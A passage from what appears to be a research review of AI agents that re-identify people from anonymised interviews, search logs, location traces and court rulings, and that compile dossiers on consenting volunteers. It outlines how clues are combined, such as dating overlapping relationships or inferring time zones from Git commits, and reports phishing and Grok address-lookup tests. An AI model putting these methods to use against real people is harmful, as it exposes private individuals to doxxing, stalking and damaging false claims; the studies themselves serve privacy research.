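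This 91.2% overstates how well the models pick the right person out of search results, because in corroboration cases the name often appeared in the results only after the model had searched for it. A cleaner test would include only the cases where search revealed the name. Even so, finding the right page seems to be harder than recognising the person on it, so better search could raise accuracy even if the models didn't improve. When the right name was in the results but the model answered incorrectly, it named a different person in 81.6% of cases.

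### Confidence as a filter

Each model also rated its confidence in every name it suggested. For the six strongest search-enabled configurations on this measure, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those rated "high" or "very high".

Part of this increase arises because the starting figures count every name suggested for an interview, though only one can be right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash suggested 2,087 people for 822 interviews, so its precision over all names could not have exceeded 39%. Keeping only the confident names removes most of the alternatives, including many second and third choices that the model never rated as likely. The precision of 89–97% is still impressive, but the low starting figures make the models look less selective than they were.

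The filter also removes correct names. Kimi K3's high-confidence names covered 39.4% of the interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra's covered 36.0% at high reasoning effort and 29.3% with reasoning switched off. Terra's precision was about 94% at both settings, so extra reasoning produced more high-confidence names without making them less reliable.

Removing web search affected the models very differently. More than 93% of the high-confidence names from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were still correct, but they covered far fewer interviews. Coverage fell from 39.4% to 12.3% for Kimi K3 and from 35.2% to 5.6% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Both models apparently became more cautious when they couldn't check their guesses. DeepSeek-V4 Flash suggested far fewer names without search but rated its confidence in 60.5% of them "high" or "very high", up from 14.9%. Of its "very high" names, 55% were correct, down from 99%.

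Even with search, the same confidence label can correspond to different levels of accuracy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the names labelled "very high" confidence were correct, but only 44% of those labelled "high" were. An attacker working with real interviews couldn't easily discover this because they wouldn't have the correct answers to check against.

Other research gives some reason to distrust the confidence of models that search. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four models 783 factual questions. Web search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73% to 87%, but made all four models' confidence a less accurate guide to whether they were right. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found a similar problem in a small model. On questions it got wrong both with and without search, its average stated confidence rose from 0.88 without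 search to 0.95 after it was trained to search.

These findings are compatible with the AgentDoxx results, because a model can be overconfident on average even if the answers it rates highest are nearly always right. Identifying a person may also offer more ways to check an answer than a factual question does, because a single profile page can match or contradict a job, a city and a career history. The filter may still work less well on people who are harder to find.

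### People who had already made themselves public

Everyone in AgentDoxx had introduced themselves to strangers on Reddit and linked to a page about themselves. Many had a film, a book or a company to promote. The sample covers 183 occupations, but journalists, filmmakers, company heads and founders, professors and actors make up 57% of it. Wen and Li warn that their figures don't estimate the risk for the general population.

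The facts in the interviews also came from public web pages. In a real interview, much of what people say about their work has never appeared online, so a search for it would find nothing. Wen and Li analysed 1,250 real interviews and found matches that passed their checks for only 3.4% of them. The comparison is loose, because they used a weaker model and stricter criteria for accepting a match, but it suggests that the rate for ordinary professionals could be far below 47%.

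The sample affects precision too, for the same reason as in the fixed pools. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Terra confidently gave roughly 35 correct names and 2 wrong ones per 100 interviews. If only one participant in ten could be found online, and wrong names were equally common for the rest, its precision would fall from 94% to about 64%. The error rate for people with no public profile could be lower, since the model would find less to support a guess, or higher, since it could only find others with similar details. AgentDoxx can't measure this rate because it includes no such people.

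The risk varied widely even among people who had publicised themselves. Averaged over the configurations, high-confidence names identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Of the high-confidence names given, 90% were correct for professors and 48% for actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, research field and publications together point to one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

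The interviews may explain part of the gap. They are about using AI at work, so actors had little reason to mention past roles. On average, the interviews contained only 25% of the facts listed for actors, compared with 44% for journalists. An interview about an actor's career might be much easier to attribute.

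## Open-web searches for the people behind anonymised records

Other studies have used records that mostly came from real people, instead of AgentDoxx's artificial interviews. The agent again had no list of candidates and could search the whole web. The researchers knew who the people were in a few of these tests, but in most of the others they had to judge whether the agent had found the right person.

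### Hacker News and Reddit users

Besides their experiments with fixed pools, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent summaries of posts by 338 Hacker News users and asked it to identify the users. The researchers knew the answers because all 338 had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed direct identifiers by much the same rules as in the LinkedIn experiment.

The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), gave 25 wrong names and abstained on nearly all the rest. Its precision was therefore 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 93%. The team's open-web experiments cost less than $2,000 altogether.

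The 67% is higher than the roughly 55% that the fixed-pool method reached at the same precision, even though the web contains far more people than a pool of 89,000. But the fixed-pool program started from a career history and had to find one particular pseudonymous account, while the web agent started from years of posts and could succeed by finding the person under their real name anywhere, such as on a staff page or in a conference programme.

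The LinkedIn links were on public Hacker News profiles, so an agent that found the account itself would have had the person's name. In AgentDoxx, Wen and Li removed search results from the source community for this reason. Unless the search tool in the Hacker News test excluded that site, some of the 226 successes could have come from finding the account.

In a smaller test on Reddit, the agent tried to identify 25 users of academic forums whose usernames revealed their real names. It named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. In another, it tried to identify 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address to get advice on their CVs, and named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Lermen and colleagues think it correctly identified a smaller share of the second group because many of them discussed general software topics without mentioning employers or projects. The 90% precision in that group is based on only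 ten names, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

Everyone in these three tests had made their identity public, as had everyone in the LinkedIn experiment. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

### From a location trace to a name

The 2013 attack on phone locations worked only for someone who already knew where the target had been. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether an agent could search the web instead of relying on that knowledge. They imagined an attacker who has bought one phone's location history from a data broker, a company that trades in such data. The history shows where the phone is at night and during the working day, and those addresses can lead to the owner's name.

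Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland gave the researchers their home address and, if they had one, their work address. The researchers simulated three weeks of location points around these addresses rather than tracking anyone, and added noise, gaps and invented leisure stops. The system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, estimated the addresses from the points, checked whether the home was in a building with one household or several, and looked for a resident who fitted the evidence. It stopped whenever the evidence became too weak.

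To see which participants the system could reasonably have named, the researchers also searched the web by hand for each one.

| What the researchers judged possible | People | Correct name | Wrong name | Narrowed to a household | No identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person | 25 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Finding the household only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

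The system named 19 people and was right about 18, who made up 42% of all participants and 72% of those the researchers judged identifiable. The 42% is closer to the success rate an attacker would have, because an attacker can't tell in advance which people are identifiable. In two of the five cases where the system gave up on an identifiable person, it had found the right name but rated the evidence as insufficient. On average, each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24.

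The Hacker News test included only people with a LinkedIn page, but this test also included 18 people whom the researchers judged impossible to name. The system gave a wrong name for one of them (6%). With so few people, the true rate could be under 1% or over 25%. That range is too wide to predict how many wrong names a search through a broker's file would produce, since such a file can cover millions of phones and many of their owners may be impossible to name.

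Thees and colleagues compare their result with a 2007 study by Krumm, who named about 5% of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data. Agents explain only part of the improvement. Krumm's software was poor at turning coordinates into addresses, and his phone directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses that drivers reported. The Swiss participants were also easier to identify because their traces were simulated around their true addresses and 19 of the 43 appeared in a public residential register. The researchers did not run a simpler program on the same traces, so they can't say how much the agent added.

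Real traces could be harder to attribute because they are noisier, or easier because they show where someone spends their free time. The system also relied on Swiss public records, and some countries have no equivalent. Thees and colleagues call their work a feasibility study, but they also draw conclusions from it about when location data is legally anonymous.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

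In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people about their views on AI and how they use it at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details. By October 2026, three research groups had written five papers describing attempts to identify participants. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University wrote or co-wrote three of the papers.

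*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) was the first study. A model picked out the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned at least one published work, and an agent searched for those works. The agent gave seven interviews its highest confidence rating. Li compared these with the publications and accepted six, rejecting the seventh because its main project seemed not to have been published yet. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

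Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had correctly identified nine people. Ko and colleagues confirmed six matches among the scientists. Two later papers covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reported 53 matches, and Wen and Li reported 43.

| Study | Group searched | Interviews attempted | Matches | Share of attempts | Share of whole group |
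|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 125 scientists | 24 | 6 | 25% | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 125 scientists | 33 | 9 | 27% | 7.2% |
| Ko and colleagues | 125 scientists | not reported | 6 | unknown | 4.8% |
| Li and colleagues | all 1,250 | 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Wen and Li | all 1,250 | 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

The shares differ mainly because the studies divide by different numbers. The 25% and 27% apply only to scientists who had talked about their past research, the easiest group to search for. As shares of all 125 scientists, the three groups' results range from about 5% to 7%. Lermen and colleagues note that they found 50% more matches than Li but tried 38% more interviews, so their success rate was almost the same.

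The shares for all 1,250 interviews are lower because most participants were not scientists. Research projects often end in a paper that names the researchers, whereas an office worker's projects may leave no public trace. Wen and Li found a higher match rate among scientists than in the other two groups, and only 3 of the 43 people they matched worked in creative jobs.

The studies also defined a match differently. Li's six matches connect interviews to specific publications. If the publication was a thesis, its only author must be the interviewee, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. The count of 53 also includes matches to small groups of candidates, while Wen and Li counted an interview only if repeated searches led to the same individual.

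The interviewer's method made these interviews unusually revealing. It opened by asking scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result. Li found that several participants gave away little at first, but revealed the details that made their project recognisable when asked follow-up questions. In one of Ko and colleagues' cases, the agent found that a participant had described their approach to research in nearly the same words as on their public profile.

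A match can embarrass the person it identifies. Li notes that some scientists doubted their own technical skills, criticised their collaborators, or described uses of AI that a journal or employer might not allow. The interview script also included an assurance to participants from the general workforce that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson told Northeastern Global News (2026) that the company follows strict procedures for removing identifying details in research where people expect anonymity. Anthropic states that it may publish de-identified responses from interviews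 completed after 23 March 2026, in line with the choices participants make during the session.

### Why nobody could confirm the matches

The researchers had no list of participants to check their answers against. Li sent Anthropic a few of the matches to verify, but the replies Li describes were about consent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure who is behind a transcript unless the participant confirms it.

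The researchers instead checked whether the details in the interview fitted the person. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agent was searching for someone who fitted those details. If an agent searches for a marine biologist in Portugal who studies sponges, the person it finds will match on all three points, whether or not that person gave the interview. Details that were not used in the search, such as the size of the team or the year a project stalled, are a better test. Li's comparisons covered methods, timelines and the make-up of teams, so they probably included some such details.

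Lermen and colleagues rejected two of the eleven names their agent proposed because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile. Their 82% precision is the share of names that passed this check. The true precision could be lower, since a wrong person's profile may not contradict the transcript.

Wen and Li's first search gave a confident answer for 124 of the 1,250 interviews, but 60 of those answers pointed to the published dataset itself and 3 to a business, which left 61 individuals. A second search on the 60 identified another 11. To check these 72 matches, they repeated the search and kept a match if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. Forty-two matches passed, and a separate procedure added one.

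Thirty of the 72 confident answers failed when the researchers repeated the search. Some of those 30 may still have been right, because a later run can miss the person. Passing this check doesn't prove that a match is correct either, since the same model can make the same mistake every time. If an interview describes a freelance illustrator in a small city where only one illustrator has a website, every run may find that person, even if the interviewee is a different illustrator.

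Agreement between separate groups would be better evidence. Three groups searched the scientists' interviews and reported six, nine and six matches, but they did not publish the names, to protect participants. Ko and colleagues couldn't tell whether their six people were the same as Li's. The three sets could contain as few as nine different scientists or as many as 21. The groups could at least compare their answers privately to find out how often they had named the same person for the same interview.

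### AOL's search logs, twenty years later

Ko and colleagues also tested an agent on the search histories that AOL released in 2006. They kept histories with more than 200 queries and some clue to the user's location, then removed those in which users had identified themselves directly, for example by searching for their own name. From the rest, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent, which used Google's Gemini and could search the web, proposed names, and the researchers found public evidence to support ten of them.

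The agent could identify some of the ten because they had made searches about a business that matched public registration records. It could identify others by combining clues about their profession with details of local life, or from the title of an unusual project or a competition they had entered.

The researchers chose histories that were rich in clues, so the result of ten out of 40 can't be generalised to all AOL users. The matches also depend on the researchers' judgement, as in the interview studies. But the result shows that an agent can do much of the work that reporters did by hand in 2006. The agent found plausible names two decades later, even though the passage of time is one of the traditional sources of practical obscurity. As with the Netflix records, a match also exposes everything else in the history, which can include searches about illness, debt or family trouble.

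### How clues build up over a conversation

A search log contains only what a person decided to type, but a chatbot can ask for more. Ko and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions knee pain, which reveals almost nothing. If the chatbot asks how they were injured, the person may say when and where it happened and what they were doing. Each answer is harmless by itself, but the answers together fit far fewer people than any one of them does.

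The researchers tested this on ChatGPT conversations from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. From 1,916 conversations, a model selected 30 that raised privacy concerns, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. They then gave all 30 to an agent with web access, which named one person.

The agent identified the person in stages. A rough location and an affiliation left many candidates. The person's role and research topic narrowed these to a group or field, and hints about publications left only a few people. Finally, the agent compared the dates of events mentioned in the conversations with public career histories, and only one person matched. The clues came from different points in the conversations, so removing the most revealing message might not have been enough to protect the person.

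The agent named one person from 30 conversations, which is 3% of the conversations. At most 12 people wrote them, so it named at least one in 12 of those people. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the candidates to a broad group.

The researchers could check this name better than the others because they knew who belonged to the group, and the agent had named one of its members. Picking a member of a 12-person group from the whole web is strong evidence that the agent traced the conversations to the right group, but weaker evidence that it chose the right member, because the researchers did not know who had written which conversation. Colleagues often share an employer, a city and a research field, so the agent may have combined clues from several of them.

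### Swiss court decisions

The main negative result comes from Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023). For *Anonymity at Risk?*, they worked with the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland, which removes people's names from the rulings it publishes. They asked several models to name the people in 7,673 rulings from 2019, and the court, which knows the names, checked the guesses. Only one person was named correctly, by two small models trained on Swiss legal texts.

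The study gives little evidence of what GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, could do. The researchers tried it on only 50 rulings, and it kept responding that the text did not contain the person's name, which they suggest may reflect OpenAI's privacy training. On Wikipedia biographies with the names masked, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right within five guesses 71% of the time, but Wikipedia is an easy test because models have been trained on a lot of text about the people in it.

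None of the models in the main test could look anything up. For a second test, the researchers found seven rulings that they could connect to named people by hand, and collected about 100 news articles on each. They mixed these with 1,000 unrelated articles and used a program to retrieve the passages that best matched each ruling. Given these passages, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in five of the seven cases and the full name in one, while no model identified anyone without them.

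This suggests that the models failed on the rulings mostly because they lacked the right articles, not because they couldn't interpret them. Wen and Li found similar results in AgentDoxx, where models usually named the right person once the name had appeared in the search results. But in the Swiss test, people had already done the hardest part of the search by collecting the articles, so the results do not show whether an agent could find them alone.

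Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2023 study with a current agent. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still relied on that study when it described the risk for well-anonymised Swiss rulings as low. Kim and colleagues have since tested newer models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, but they measured what the models could infer about people, not whether the models could identify an unnamed person.

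The finding of minimal risk therefore applies to models without web access and should not reassure courts about today's agents. The risk could still be low for most rulings, because few cases receive enough press coverage to connect them to a name. Nyffenegger and colleagues found only seven suitable cases, partly because such coverage is rare in Switzerland and partly because the search took so much work. A rerun with agents would be easier to score than the interview studies, since the court could again check the names.

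## Dossiers on consenting volunteers, compared with paid investigators

The agents given interviews, search logs and location traces tried to name the people behind them. A suspicious employer or a jealous ex-partner already knows the person's name and wants to find out everything else. An agent doing this for them has to collect facts scattered across many sites, decide which ones concern the right person, and work out what they imply together.

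Paleka and colleagues tested this by having an agent investigate consenting volunteers and comparing it with professional investigators. They then asked the volunteers to check what the agent had written about them, so the volunteers could supply the ground truth that the studies of redacted interviews lacked.

### Earlier profiles, written for phishing

Two years earlier, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, used a GPT-4o agent to write short profiles of people. A model then used the profiles to write *spear phishing* emails, which try to trick a particular person into clicking a link. The 101 participants were recruited around universities. They had stated their affiliation and field of work, and expected marketing emails. The agent usually read two to five sources per person.

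The researchers scored the profiles themselves and rated 88% as accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little information, and 4% described somebody else. These shares apply to the 51 participants who received AI-written emails, so the 88% represents about 45 people, and the true rate could be anywhere from 77% to 95%. "Useful" meant useful for writing an email, and a list of research interests and colleagues could be enough for that. Collecting similar information by hand took the team 23 minutes per person for four people, while the automated process cost about four cents per email.

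Of the people who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. But 54% also clicked the link in an email written by human experts, although everyone in that group received the same text about a research project. The detailed profiles therefore gave the AI no measurable advantage over a message written for anyone who worked or studied at a university.

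The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), repeats the 88% figure but is not a replication. The closest thing to a later test is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers emailed about 7,700 people during a university's phishing awareness training. Their programs started with only email addresses and found public information about 3,310 of the recipients (43%).

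In a study by Czybik and colleagues, 10.0% of recipients clicked when a model had personalised the email, compared with 3.9% for generic emails and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand. The model-personalised emails cost about $0.03 each. The researchers used only freely available models and a simple web search, and consider their results a lower bound. The click rate was highest among people with a low to medium amount of public information, so even limited information can be enough to deceive someone.

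### Three investigators and 88 questions

Writing a phishing email takes only a few facts. Paleka and colleagues tested how much an agent can discover with more time and money, and hired three experienced private investigators for comparison. Both the agent and the investigators had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as their families, relationships and homes. The results below appear in two press accounts of the study, one from a Chinese technology outlet (爱范儿, *AI 已经能开盒所有人*, 2026) and one from a Russian security news site (Antipov, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, 2026).

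| | Average cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, at the point where it matched them | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent therefore cost about one-eighteenth as much as the investigators at the same accuracy. With the larger budget, it cost a quarter as much as they did, and the share of questions it answered was 23 percentage points higher. Antipov reports that the agent answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could.

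The contest allowed only online research, so the investigators couldn't telephone people, interview witnesses or visit places, as they normally would. Watching a house for an hour, for example, may show whether two people live together when online research can't. The investigators could use their usual professional tools, paid databases and AI. The 55% therefore doesn't measure how well people do without AI, and an investigator who relied heavily on a chatbot may have been competing against a better AI system.

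The agent's 78% also isn't directly comparable with the investigators' 55%. The agent improved when its spending more than quadrupled, and the investigators might have improved too if they had worked for 16 hours instead of four. Comparing costs at equal accuracy is more informative, but even then the two figures cover different things. The investigators' $284 is about four hours' pay at their average rate of $72 an hour, whereas the $16 is only the cost of running an agent that the researchers had already built. The cost of building it would matter a great deal to someone investigating one person but hardly at all to someone investigating thousands.

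The sample is small, with only seven volunteers and about a dozen questions per volunteer. The 88 answers aren't independent, because the agent could miss most of the questions about one volunteer with a common name and no social media. The margin of error for the agent's true accuracy is therefore wider than the 68% to 85% range that independent answers would give. The percentage of correct answers also counts wrong and blank answers the same, although a client who acts on the answers would much prefer a blank to a wrong one.

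### What a $100 dossier contained

In the larger part of the study, the agent had no list of questions. It received a volunteer's name and enough information to tell them apart from others with the same name, and wrote a dossier on whatever it could find. It produced about 140 dossiers, which averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each.

The agent had no access to closed government or company systems. Paleka and colleagues describe its sources as ones that anyone can query online, which is the right standard for judging what a stranger could find out. But these sources included commercial databases, some of which search data from past leaks, so they went well beyond what people had chosen to publish. Posting less might therefore not have protected the volunteers from exposure.

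Eighty-nine volunteers read their dossiers in full and answered a questionnaire, rating the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% reported at least one striking discovery, and the median number of such discoveries was 11. The two press accounts describe these discoveries differently. 爱范儿 reported that they shocked the volunteers, while Antipov reported that the volunteers thought the information would have been extremely hard to find. Shock doesn't show that something was hard to find, because a person can be shocked by an old post that any search engine would have turned up.

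The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At the investigators' hourly rate, 30 hours would cost about $2,200, or 22 times as much as the dossier. The volunteers' estimate is weak evidence by itself, because most people have little idea how long an investigation takes, but the contest suggests it is at least plausible. In the contest, $16 of the agent's work matched about four hours of an investigator's. At that rate $100 would match about 25 hours, though the rate may well be different for longer investigations.

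About 50 volunteers did not rate their dossiers, which could bias the results in either direction. Some may have found theirs too dull to finish, and others too upsetting. Under the pessimistic assumption that none of them would have reported a striking discovery, the share would fall from 80% to about half of all volunteers, which is still high.

At $100 each, dossiers on all 10,000 employees of a large company would cost $1 million. Paying investigators to spend 30 hours on each employee would cost more than $21 million, and it would be hard to find enough investigators. Governments and large organisations can therefore now afford to investigate people they have no particular reason to suspect. A stalker needs only one dossier and can afford $100, but may not be able to afford $2,200 for an investigator.

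### How the agent reached some of its conclusions

In one dossier, the agent concluded that a volunteer had had an affair. It had pieced together when the volunteer was with a former partner and when their current relationship began, and the two relationships overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair and said they thought they had hidden it well.

Inferring that two relationships overlapped takes only two dates, that of the latest sign that the first was continuing and that of the earliest sign that the second had started. Suppose a photograph posted in June shows someone on holiday with one partner, and a later anniversary message to another partner implies they got together in April. Neither post is secret, and each partner may have seen only one of them. Anyone who reads both can work out that the relationships overlapped by about two months.

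The same reasoning can easily go wrong. If the holiday took place in February and the photograph went online in June, there may have been no overlap. A couple may also count their anniversary from the day they met. The volunteer could confirm what happened, but an outsider with the same dossier would have to trust the agent's interpretation of the dates.

Paleka and colleagues report that the agent also inferred time zones from Git commits, which are saved records of changes to code. A commit normally records the time on the programmer's computer and its difference from universal time. If a programmer's commits are usually eight hours ahead of universal time but only one hour ahead for three weeks, the programmer probably spent those weeks abroad. A time zone covers too many people to locate anyone by itself, but it can rule out a namesake on another continent. The inferred time zone can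 also be wrong, for instance if someone travels without changing the clock on their laptop.

One volunteer whose address the agent found said that, as far as they knew, it wasn't recorded anywhere online and the agent must have deduced it. People usually search for an address by looking for a page that states it, so someone who finds no such page for their own address may reasonably feel safe. But the volunteer was guessing at the agent's method, and one of the commercial databases may have contained the address.

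The agent also connected some volunteers with their pseudonymous accounts. The matching experiments involved the same task, but here the agent had already collected thousands of words about the person, and each fact in a dossier can serve as auxiliary information for the next link.

### What relatives and friends give away

According to Antipov, some of the unexpected discoveries came from information that the volunteers' relatives and acquaintances had posted online. The agent found that one volunteer was related to a senior military officer, which was not publicly known. Another dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. A third volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know.

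People can delete their own posts, but they have little control over what other people's posts reveal about them. If a man never mentions his sister online but her husband posts a captioned family photograph, anyone can find the relationship. What the sister writes about their childhood can then be linked to him too. 爱范儿 adds that nobody can foresee how others will interpret an ordinary detail ten years after it was posted.

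Relatives also complicate the ethics of the study. The volunteers had given informed consent and the study had undergone an ethics review, but a relative in a psychiatric institution had presumably not consented. Any thorough dossier on one person will contain information about several others, and some of it may be more sensitive than anything about the dossier's subject.

Volunteers are also less reliable judges of these passages. They know where they live and whom they have dated, but may be unsure whether an uncle ever went bankrupt or why their grandparents divorced. A volunteer could therefore mark a true claim about their family as false, or accept one that the agent invented.

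### Errors and the harm they could do

Almost 97% of the volunteers who rated their dossiers found at least one error, although the dossiers received an accuracy rating of 8.2 out of 10. The dossiers were long, so nearly all of them could contain an error even if few of their statements were false. A closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. In a dossier of 300 statements, 3% is nine false ones. If each statement had the same independent 3% chance of being false, only about one dossier of that length in 10,000 would have no errors.

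On that assumption, almost every volunteer should have found an error, and the few who found none may have missed some. A text of 12,800 words takes most of an hour to read, and a wrong year in an education history is easy to overlook.

The 3% error rate is also an average over easy and hard statements. Many facts in a dossier, such as a person's employer or university, are simple to find and confirm. The error rate is probably higher for conclusions the agent had to infer, including the ones people would most want to keep private.

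Some errors were harmless. In one dossier, the agent found a Facebook account that the family had created for its cat and attributed it to the volunteer's sister. The agent may have made this linking error because the account was connected to the family and perhaps had the same surname.

Other errors were more serious. The agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could ruin a career. An agent can make this mistake when it finds no confirmation of a prize or job and treats that as evidence of a lie. Confirmation can be missing because old web pages disappear and because many real achievements were never on a web page.

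Of the false statements the study assessed for harm, 13% could have done major damage. At nine false statements per dossier, that would be about one such statement per person. This is a rough estimate, because the figure of 300 statements is assumed and the harmful errors may have been concentrated in a few dossiers. But it suggests that someone who commissioned dossiers on a hundred job applicants could easily receive dozens of damaging falsehoods.

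The volunteers could recognise these errors because the dossiers were about them, but an employer or a landlord could not. A reader who checks ten statements and finds them all correct will tend to believe the eleventh, even if it is an accusation. At an error rate of 3%, ten randomly chosen statements will all be correct about 74% of the time, so such a check would usually find nothing wrong. The applicant may never learn that the dossier exists, and so has no chance to correct it.

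Accurate dossiers can also do harm. Twenty-seven percent of the volunteers said the information in their dossiers could seriously harm them or people close to them.

### Volunteers as subjects and as judges

People are the best available judges of most facts about their own lives. When a volunteer confirmed an affair, for example, there was little reason to doubt it.

But volunteers have reasons not to be candid. Someone who wants to hide an affair from the researchers can mark a true claim about it as false, which would make the agent look less accurate than it is. A high accuracy rating also doesn't mean the dossier is complete. A volunteer can honestly give full marks to a dossier that misses the most important secret in their life, as long as everything in it is correct. In the terms used for matching, the ratings mostly measure precision. The contest did measure how much of the sought-after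 information the agent found, but for only seven people.

The volunteers also do not represent the public. Someone hiding from a violent former partner, for example, has good reason not to let researchers compile a dossier that includes a home address. Such people may be harder to investigate because they are careful, or they may have more to lose from a single discovery. Volunteers may also be more active online than average, which would make them easier to profile. The study did not test what happens when someone tries to mislead the agent, except in the case of one volunteer for whom the researchers planted false clues.

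The researchers did not release the agent. They argue that companies should test new models for their ability to investigate private individuals, as they do for cyberattacks. They also warn about the power such agents would give governments if there were no legal limits.

The volunteers were divided on what AI assistants should do when someone asks for a profile of a person. Those surveyed had more to go on than most people in opinion surveys, since they had just read what an agent could find out about them, and some were probably still upset by it. Even so, fewer than half (42%) thought that assistants should usually refuse, and 14% thought that they should usually help.

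## What has been observed in products and in real misuse

There is much less evidence about how often people use commercial chatbots to look up strangers. Unlike the volunteers who read their dossiers, people looked up this way cannot consent to the search or point out its mistakes.

Some of the evidence comes from demonstrations by a system's builders, and some from journalists who tested a product as any customer could. Neither shows that anyone has misused these abilities. The evidence of misuse comes from companies' disclosures about accounts they have banned and from a few reports of harm to particular people.

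### Glasses that put a name to a face

In the autumn of 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a pair of camera glasses that could find a stranger's name from their face, then their phone number and home address. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reports that the students used ready-made Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which sell for a few hundred dollars, and so could concentrate on the software. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes the system as something big technology companies had refused to release because of the danger.

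A face search engine made the identification, and the language model helped combine the results from the searches and public databases. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence about face recognition than about language models, although the model reduced the work of reading and sorting the results.

The students tried the glasses around the Harvard campus. According to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, they did not release the system but published advice on how people can remove themselves from the databases it used. Their video shows the glasses working, but not how often they found nothing or named the wrong person. People at a university may also be unusually easy to find because so many of them appear in captioned photographs online.

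### Guessing where a photograph was taken

In April 2025, ChatGPT users began sharing the answers they got when they asked OpenAI's new models, o3 and o4-mini, where a photograph was taken. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reports that the chatbot correctly located five of eight test photographs. With so few photographs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 86%. PetaPixel warned that ChatGPT gives wrong answers confidently, but when it wrongly placed a photograph of Birmingham in northern England, its answer included a caveat that the site was uncertain.

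ChatGPT's memory can distort informal tests like this one. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he had to switch memory off first, because the model would otherwise use information from his earlier conversations. A tester who leaves memory on may therefore think the model worked out a location from the landscape when it used stored information about where the tester lives.

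A second post, Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (2025), describes a better-controlled comparison that Sam Patterson ran between himself and o3. Patterson is a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a picture was taken. He guessed better in three of five rounds, but o3 had a narrowly higher total score because its guesses were closer in the rounds it won. Patterson also gave o3 images with false GPS coordinates in the file. The model identified a mismatch between coordinates in Bangkok and a scene from the coffee-growing Andes, so it was evidently using the scenery and not just the file's hidden data.

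Five rounds are too few to rank anyone. The controlled tests on Reddit photographs are a better guide to accuracy, and in those tests models often got the country right but the town wrong. The trend does show how easily people could gain access to this ability. At the time of Willison's test, the models were included in a $20-a-month subscription, and using them took no skill.

The testers mostly used their own pictures, and none of these accounts involves someone locating a person against their will. PetaPixel, citing the news site TechCrunch, raises the worry that someone could work out where a person is from a picture that person has just posted on Instagram. OpenAI described the ability to TechCrunch as part of the visual reasoning that the two models bring to ChatGPT.

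### Home addresses from Grok

Finding a home address from a name takes less inference than finding a place from a photograph, and can do more damage. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré reports that the technology site Futurism tested Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, in December 2025. (*Doxxing* means exposing someone's private details, typically their name or address, without consent.) The journalists gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures.

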